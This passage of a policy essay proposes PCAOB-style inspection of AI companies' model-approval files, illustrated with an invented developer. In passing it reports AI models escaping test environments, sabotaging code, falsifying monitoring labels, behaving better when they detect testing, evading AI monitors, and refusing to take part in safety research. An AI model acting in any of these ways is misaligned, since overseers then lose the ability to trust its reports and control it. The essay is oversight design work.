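| Biology knowledge and refusals | SecureBio | Standard tests, plus questions from its own virologists |
| Attempts to escape isolation | OpenAI's AI models | Teams of models try to reach the internet |
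| Attacks on the safeguards | An automated OpenAI system | The system searches for ways around them |
| Alerts from staff use | OpenAI's automated monitors | The monitors flag behaviour, and OpenAI reviews the alerts |

The first two tests were exploratory, so they may have had little influence on the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers cybersecurity, self-improvement and the model's use inside OpenAI.

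### Evidence produced by AI systems

AI now produces a good part of the safety evidence. OpenAI uses AI to attack its own containment and to monitor the activity of other models. This is partly unavoidable, because no human team could review everything that thousands of AI agents do. The approver therefore has to know how reliable the AI checker is, just as an auditor who relies on a company's sales report has to test the system that produced it.

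Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI monitor reads 10,000 records of staff using a new model and flags 20 as unsafe. Staff check those 20 and agree about 15. This shows how often the monitor's flags are wrong, but not how many unsafe records it missed. To estimate that, staff read 300 of the other 9,980 records, chosen at random, and see nothing unsafe. If 1% of those 9,980 records were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So the monitor could plausibly have missed around 100 unsafe records, several times the 15 that staff confirmed.

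An AI checker may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, particularly if the same company trained both. Unlike a sales ledger, the model under test may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests for this behaviour, along with outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models.

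OpenAI also tests how easily its monitors can follow a model's reasoning. Cheating is easier to catch when the model's written reasoning includes the plan to cheat. The reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but only while it matches what the model goes on to do.

### What outside readers found

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, made the broadest criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He compared the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published from tests for dangerous capabilities with the companies' conclusions. The models often scored well on tests related to biological weapons or hacking, yet the companies usually did not explain why those scores meant the models were safe. He also argued that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities and had published too little for outsiders to judge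 how large the shortfall was.

He worked only from public documents, so a company might have had a good argument that it didn't publish. His criticism is therefore strongest about what the public could verify. An audit inspector who read only the published opinion would face a similar limit, because the opinion contains almost none of the evidence.

METR has been able to see more. It first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public.

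The second review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report and then the revised version of 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the revised report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

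The third review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR read the argument and some unpublished material and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The quotation is from the updated version of the review, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

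This is the closest thing in AI to a Part I.A finding. Readers of the risk report had less reason to believe that the risk was very low than Anthropic thought. As with a Part I.A finding, this doesn't mean that the conclusion was false, and the risk may well have been very low.

METR's three reviews can't be used to calculate a deficiency rate. They cover one company, which took part voluntarily, and each considers a single argument rather than a sample of approvals. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to invite a reviewer. METR also has no published standard to apply, so it decides for itself what "adequately" means.

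Companies have since become somewhat more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR (2026) states in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the missing passages matter, even if they can't read them.

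In November, OpenAI went further and announced "embedded" assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the behaviour of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers secure on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and how disputes are settled. If the assessors can choose what to look at and publish unwelcome findings, they could see far more than a reader of system cards. But this is a pilot, and a company can normally stop inviting its assessors.

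### How approval differs from an audit

An auditor is not fully independent, because the client pays it, but it belongs to a separate firm, signs an opinion under its own name, and answers to a regulator that can fine it or bar it from auditing. The people who approve an AI model usually work for the developer, and many of them own shares in it. If they say no, their employer loses revenue and may fall behind a competitor.

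Auditors also follow evidence standards that somebody else wrote. Those standards leave plenty to judgement but include definite rules, such as a ban on relying solely on answers from the audited company's staff. AI developers share no comparable rules on how hard a tester must try to draw out a model's abilities, or on how to check an AI grader. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it when its models outgrow it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

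Some of this flexibility is justified. Accountants have had generations to learn how accounts go wrong, while the models of 2026 can do things that nobody knew how to test for in 2023. A detailed standard written in 2023 would have missed much of what matters now. A company could still commit to its standard before it sees a particular model's results, which would make it harder to weaken the standard for a model it badly wants to release.

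### What the law requires

Current laws are based partly on AI companies' own safety frameworks, as GovAI notes, and they leave most of the approval decision to the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

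SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation, and no agency routinely inspects approval files under it. A developer with a vague framework also has less to comply with than one with precise commitments. The state can still go to court. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards.

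New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill.

The EU comes closest to giving a public body the power to inspect an approval. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. It can also ask for access to the model and its source code.

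A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, explains how to comply with the Act. Under the code, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI commits to update its report if it has reason to believe the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", and to consider every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update.

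US federal law has no equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could check what |
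|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions |

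The MONITOR Act would move final approval from the developer to the government. The SAFE AI Act would give officials the closest view of how a company reaches its decisions, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. By then, companies would probably have approved several more generations of models.

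## How could approvals of AI models be inspected?

Inspectors could check an AI company's approvals much as the PCAOB checks audits. They would take a past decision, read the evidence the company had at the time, and judge whether it was enough to support the decision. If a company approves only about a dozen models a year, inspectors could read every file. One year of results would be weak evidence of how reliable the company's process is, so the individual findings would matter more than the deficiency rate.

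No regulator is known to inspect approvals of AI models routinely. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

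### Proposals that draw on audit oversight

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes to find what made them work. They support an oversight board for AI auditors, citing the PCAOB's experience. The board would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and perhaps vet them before they get access to a company's systems. They also propose having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay for the work, and registering the results of every audit. They wrote mainly about software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring tools.

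*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outsider reviews whether a company follows its own safety framework. One option is to turn each promise into specific controls, such as naming two staff to monitor whether a safety case stays accurate after release, and to test a random sample of those controls. A company with a weak framework could pass, because reviewers would not judge whether the framework is good enough. Possible reviewers include a Big Four accounting firm, whose financial audits the PCAOB inspects, working with an AI evaluation organization such as METR.

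*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest proposal. Private auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, at one of four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second level, auditors spend months on the work, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and read logs and decision records. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

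Brundage and colleagues also want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors", which could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Some of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

The design below would produce a count of approvals signed without enough evidence, which none of these three proposals would do. It combines parts of all three with PCAOB practice, but none of the researchers has proposed it as a whole. The example is an invented developer, Wrenfield, which makes 12 deployment approvals a year, some for the public and some for its own staff. In March 2027, it approves a model called Wren 4 for public release.

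### A standard, a signature and a register

An audit inspector can fault a team for relying on an untested sales report because a written standard forbids it. METR had no such standard when it judged part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate. AI inspectors would need a written evidence standard, and the company would need to know it before seeing a model's test results. Some of its rules could be definite:

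- The tests cover the version of the model that people will use, with the same safeguards and settings.
- The file includes every test run for the decision, including those with unwelcome results.
- Someone who did not build the model has checked the tests on which the decision depends.
- If the company claims that the model cannot do something dangerous, the file records how hard testers tried to make it do so.

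An outside body should write the standard, because Wrenfield would be tempted to set itself a lenient one. The standard should not be too detailed. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors in Belgium made fewer errors under more rule-based standards, but they also cite research indicating that very detailed rules encourage box-ticking.

A named senior person would then sign one sentence stating that the evidence in the file is enough to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable for the stated use. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

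Inspectors also need a complete list of approvals. The PCAOB can identify audits because public companies file their audit opinions with the SEC. An AI approval may leave no public trace, especially if only staff use the model. Wrenfield would therefore register every decision to let staff or the public use a new model, to give an existing model important new powers, or to loosen a safeguard. It would also register refusals and delays so inspectors could see whether its reviews ever stop anything.

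The standard has to define what counts as one approval. Otherwise Wrenfield could lower its deficiency rate by splitting an easy approval into five, or hide a weak approval inside a larger one.

To find models missing from the register, inspectors would have to start from other records, such as the company's use of computing power, and look for models running without an approval, because checking the register's entries would not reveal an omission. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically hard and that less intensive audits will probably have to take the company's word, so a determined company might still hide a model.

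### Freezing the file

Audit firms get 14 days to assemble their files, but a digital approval file needs no such period. When the signatory signs, Wrenfield's computers calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that would be different if even one letter of the file changed. Wrenfield sends the inspectors only the hash, which reveals nothing about the file's contents. When the inspectors later open the file, they calculate the hash again and compare it with the one they received to check that the file hasn't changed.

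This would have exposed what KPMG did with its leaked inspection lists, because any work added to an old file would change the hash. Wrenfield could still keep later evidence in a separate, dated folder. Inspectors would read it but judge the approval on the frozen file.

A hash shows that nobody has changed the file, but someone could have invented a test result in it before signing. The company should also hash the raw test logs as the tests run, which would make it harder to fake a convincing record of the tests afterwards.

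### Checks the company cannot foresee

If inspectors read all 12 files, Wrenfield would gain nothing by guessing which ones they would pick, but it could still polish the parts it expected them to check. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients noticed cleaner conditions during inspection periods.

Inspectors should therefore choose what to check after Wrenfield has frozen the file. They would examine every claim on which the decision depends and a random sample of the rest. If the Wren 4 file contained 60 lesser claims and six didn't match the evidence, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the six 92% of the time.

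A developer with hundreds of approvals would need a different plan. Inspectors could read the files for every public release and for a random sample of the other approvals. They should publish the results of the random sample separately, because the PCAOB's headline rate does not separate random selections from the rest. Logothetis also wants PCAOB inspections to become less predictable.

### Tracing claims and repeating tests

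An AI approver may accept a table of test results without checking it, just as an audit team may rely on company data it hasn't tested. To check such a table, inspectors would trace the claim back to the table, then to the grades for individual answers, and then to the raw log of what testers asked and what the model did. They would also confirm that the log came from the version Wrenfield approved.

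Then they would repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of work to expose careless testing and cherry-picked results, but not problems in areas that auditors never sample.

AI models do not give the same answers every time, so inspectors repeating a test need to allow for some variation in the results. Suppose the file states that Wren 4 refuses 98% of dangerous biology requests, and inspectors try 100 new requests of the same kind. If the 98% figure is right, the model would still refuse 95 or fewer in about 5% of tests of this size. A result of 95 would therefore be a reason to test more, but not enough for a finding. A result of 90 or fewer would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would occur in only about one in 29,000 such tests if the figure were right. The requests should be new because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

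Inspectors should check evidence most closely when AI produced it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that AI research assistants could weaken safeguards or put subtle bugs into the tools that monitor other models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and confirmed no cases of sabotage. Two of the models often refused to take part in safety research, which could also leave a gap in the evidence if nobody noticed.

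In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described frontier models sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used in AI monitoring. If a model falsifies labels, a table built from them will be wrong even if every calculation in it is correct. Inspectors should have people regrade a random sample of AI-graded records, and should repeat the most important tests with a grader from another developer.

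The model may also behave differently for inspectors. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce found models answered more cautiously when they identified the user as AI lab staff. The average effects were small, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognized the person. Inspectors could run some of the tests through accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts and compare the answers.

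Inspectors would need to talk to AI company staff as well as read documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Staff may not speak openly for fear of retaliation, so Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and anonymous reporting.

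A test may measure the wrong thing even when it is repeated perfectly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Inspectors therefore also have to ask whether a test supports the claim based on it, even if the test was run honestly.

### A reply, then two grades

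If inspectors could not find support for a claim, they would send Wrenfield a provisional finding, the equivalent of the PCAOB's comment form. Wrenfield would have, say, ten working days to point to evidence that existed when it signed. This would protect Wrenfield from inspectors' mistakes, such as missing a log stored in another system. New tests could show that the risk is low, but they would not remove the finding. The inspectors would record the reply and their reasons for keeping or dropping the finding.

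The final report would include two grades for each approval, one for whether the evidence at the time was enough and one for whether the conclusion has since proved wrong. The table shows how the grades could combine for Wren 4.

| | No sign that the conclusion was wrong | Conclusion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Testing was thorough, and nobody has found a way around the safeguards | Testing was thorough, but a user invented a new way around the safeguards |
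| **Unsupported** | Nobody tested the released version, but it refuses dangerous requests reliably | Nobody tested the released version, and it answers dangerous requests |

Inspectors of AI approvals could spot a wrong conclusion more easily than PCAOB inspectors can, because they could run the model itself. A few hundred requests might disprove a claim about what the model refuses to do. But no practical number of tests could confirm that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, so "no sign" of an error would often mean only that nobody knows whether the conclusion is right.

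### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Inspectors can usually tell whether a claim matches a log, but deciding whether 500 test questions are enough to justify a release takes judgement. Trained inspectors can disagree even about simpler things. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

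*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, little better than guessing. After it, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements made with strong confidence.

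Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated human agreement at 77% for the 92 pairs in the final test. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The margin of error was about ten points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

These results apply only loosely to approval files. Predicting which research idea will pay off is probably harder than judging whether a finished test supports a claim. But the 77% figure comes from pairs selected for clear differences, and many approvals will be borderline.

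The effect of discussion suggests having two inspectors grade each approval separately, discuss any disagreement, and then record a final grade and their confidence in it. If they still disagreed, the report would list the approval as disputed rather than unsupported. AI models could help trace thousands of claims to logs, but people should decide whether the evidence is enough, at least until models do better on tests like this one.

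An AI inspector's findings also depend on its instructions. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model tested in *SoundnessBench* (2026), caught only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound and accepted all the sound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about 26% of the sound ones. Among 100 proposals, ten of them unsound, the standard instructions would produce about one finding and the aggressive ones about 29. Inspectors who changed an AI tool's instructions between years could therefore change the deficiency rate even if the approvals stayed the same. They should rerun some old files whenever they change the tool.

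### What inspectors would publish

A yearly notice about Wrenfield could begin with these counts:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Approvals on the register | 12 |
| Approvals inspected | 12 |
| Approvals with a provisional finding | 3 |
| Provisional findings dropped after the company replied | 1 |
| Unsupported approvals | 2 |
| Unsupported approvals whose conclusion was also wrong | 1 |

The notice would also include how inspectors chose the claims they checked and their reasons for dropping any finding. If the PCAOB published a similar notice, outsiders would know whether the Board removed findings against EY in 2026.

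PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* provide for leaving out even an audit client's industry to keep the client anonymous. An AI developer signs for its own product, so there is no separate client to protect, and the notice could normally name the model. But if criminals could exploit a weakness, inspectors could publish the count at once and withhold the details until the company had fixed the problem, for at most 90 days. Audit firms get 12 months to fix quality control problems, which would be too long for AI developers because they may have replaced the model several times by then.

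Someone also has to decide what to redact from the published findings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". It would be safer for the inspectors to make the final decision on redactions after hearing the company, and to state whether the redacted passages affect their conclusions.

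### What 12 approvals can show

If inspectors read all 12 files and find two unsupported approvals, the rate for that year is 17%, with no sampling error. But a customer deciding whether to trust next year's approvals needs to know how reliable the approval process is, and 12 results are weak evidence of that.

| Unsupported approvals | Rate that year | 95% interval for the underlying process |
|---|---|---|
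| 0 of 12 | 0% | Up to 22% (one-sided) |
| 1 of 12 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% |
| 2 of 12 | 17% | 2% to 48% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 10% to 65% |

For two findings, the lower limit is 2% and the upper limit is 48%. A process that fails 2% of the time would produce two or more unsupported approvals in only 2.5% of years, and one that fails 48% of the time would produce two or fewer in only 2.5% of years. For a year with no findings, the upper limit is 22%, the failure rate at which 12 sound approvals in a row would happen 5% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

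Changes from year to year would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose Wrenfield has two unsupported approvals one year and none the next. Even if its process had not changed, both failures would fall in the first year about 24% of the time. Inspectors would need to see 59 sound approvals in a row, nearly five years' worth, before they could conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate was below 5%.

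Combining results from several companies gives a more precise estimate of their average failure rate. If six developers each made 12 approvals and inspectors found all 72 supported, the upper limit for the average failure rate would be about 4%. That figure would be useful to a legislator, but one of the six developers could still be much worse than the others.

The calculations also assume that approvals fail independently and that the process stays the same. But the same few people may sign all 12, and a new kind of model can make old tests useless. Inspectors should therefore publish the count but not rank companies by it. A finding that nobody tested the released version is worth acting on even if it is the only one.

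### Measuring what inspectors miss

From the start, inspectors of AI approvals could use planted faults to measure how many faults they miss. A separate team would copy old approval files and damage some of the copies, for example by deleting a log, replacing a result with one from an earlier model, or changing the grades of failed tests. The team would then mix the damaged and undamaged copies and give them to inspectors without saying which were which.

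Suppose inspectors catch the fault in 14 of 20 damaged files. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%. After a year with no findings at Wrenfield, the upper limit for the failure rate would be 22% if inspectors caught every unsupported approval. It rises to 22% / 0.70, or about 32%, if they catch 70%, and to 48% if they catch only 46%.

Inspectors could use the undamaged copies to measure how often they fault a sound file, provided that other experts had already checked those files carefully. They could then use both error rates to correct their published rate with the formula for audit inspections.

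Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and they can only be of kinds someone has already thought of. Having two teams separately inspect the same real file gives a second estimate of how many gaps inspectors miss. Suppose one team finds ten gaps, the other finds eight, and five appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's ten, so if it also caught half of all the gaps, there are about 16. Together the teams found 13, so both missed about three. If the teams tend to miss the same gaps, the true number is higher.

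AI checkers need such tests too. In May 2026 Anthropic described SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of records designed to evade AI monitors. Wrenfield could also plant faults in its own draft files to see whether the signatory notices them, as long as somebody removes them before the real decision. It would learn more about its reviewers from 40 planted faults a year than from 12 approvals.

### Inspection before or after release

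An inspection after release may come too late to prevent harm. If a model helps someone build a weapon in its first week, a report three months later will not undo the damage. This is a bigger problem for AI than for auditing, because a company can correct wrong accounts, although investors may already have lost money on them.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from this model | Inspectors can prevent it if they can delay the release | Inspectors can only limit further harm |
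| Evidence | May still change | Frozen when the company signed |
| Time available | Days or weeks | Months |
| Pressure on inspectors | High, because every day of delay costs the company money | Lower |
| Main question | Is this model safe enough to release? | Did the company have enough evidence when it approved the model? |

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show the advantage of checking early, since OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. But SecureBio had only 22 days and covered one type of risk. An audit at the second level that Brundage and colleagues describe takes months, so a company would have to delay the release of a finished model to allow time for one.

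Inspectors who approve a release become partly responsible for it. If they later inspected the same decision, they would be judging their own work, which auditors' independence rules are meant to prevent. A small team could therefore check the most important claims before release, and a different team could inspect the full file afterwards.

Not every approval needs the early check. If Wrenfield offers a model only through its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw the model after a bad finding, but it cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. The case for checking first is strongest for those releases, for models with the most dangerous capabilities, and for staff use of models that could break out of their test environment.

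The later inspection should start within about two weeks of the decision. The PCAOB's usual limit of seven months would be too long, because the AI model may be out of date by then. A finding that the approval lacked support should have consequences. Homewood and colleagues consider delaying some of a company's development or deployment until it complies in key areas. Wrenfield might get 14 days to supply the missing evidence or restrict Wren 4, and would have to pass an early check for its next release. Inspection after release could prevent some harm by making the company more careful, as PCAOB inspections appear to have done with audit firms.

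### Secrets and scarce inspectors

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because approval files may describe how a model works or how to get around a safeguard. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies from 2000 to 2020. They recommend supervised reading rooms, logs of every document a reviewer opens, and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Wrenfield's files could stay in its own building, and inspectors could leave with only their notes.

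Inspectors can also leak information to the companies they inspect, as PCAOB staff did to KPMG. Inspectors should have to wait before joining a company they have inspected, and the claims they check should be chosen at random on the day they arrive to inspect.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that one at the second level would cost $1 million or more. Twelve separate audits a year would therefore cost Wrenfield $3.6 million to $7.2 million at the lowest level and at least $12 million at the second. The real cost should be lower, because inspectors would not have to relearn how the company works for each audit.

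Finding qualified inspectors may be harder than finding the money. If each inspection takes four people six weeks, twelve inspections a year at one company would take 288 person-weeks, or between six and seven full-time inspectors. Six companies would need about 40 inspectors, which is a small agency. But Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and few people understand both virology and AI testing, for example. The same specialists could work on inspections at several companies, and AI tools could do much of the routine tracing.

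### Keeping inspectors independent

The company should not choose or pay its inspectors. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they audited. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. This is a reason to rotate inspectors, although new ones will take time to learn how a company works.

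Basing evaluators inside a company creates a similar risk. Chiodo warns that they will make friends with the staff they are supposed to criticize, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Visiting teams would see less of everyday work but would find it easier to report bad news.

Inspectors also need to be independent of politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. A government agency would face other suspicions, as the dispute over the PCAOB's 2025 results shows. Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight body with several sources of funding, many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and members appointed by more than one government.

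The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Wrenfield might advertise that inspectors had read all its files, or use a clean report as a defence in court, even if the inspectors had missed most of the problems. Publishing the results of planted-fault tests every year would make this harder. If inspectors reported half as many problems as before but also caught half as many planted faults, outsiders would know not to credit the company with an improvement.
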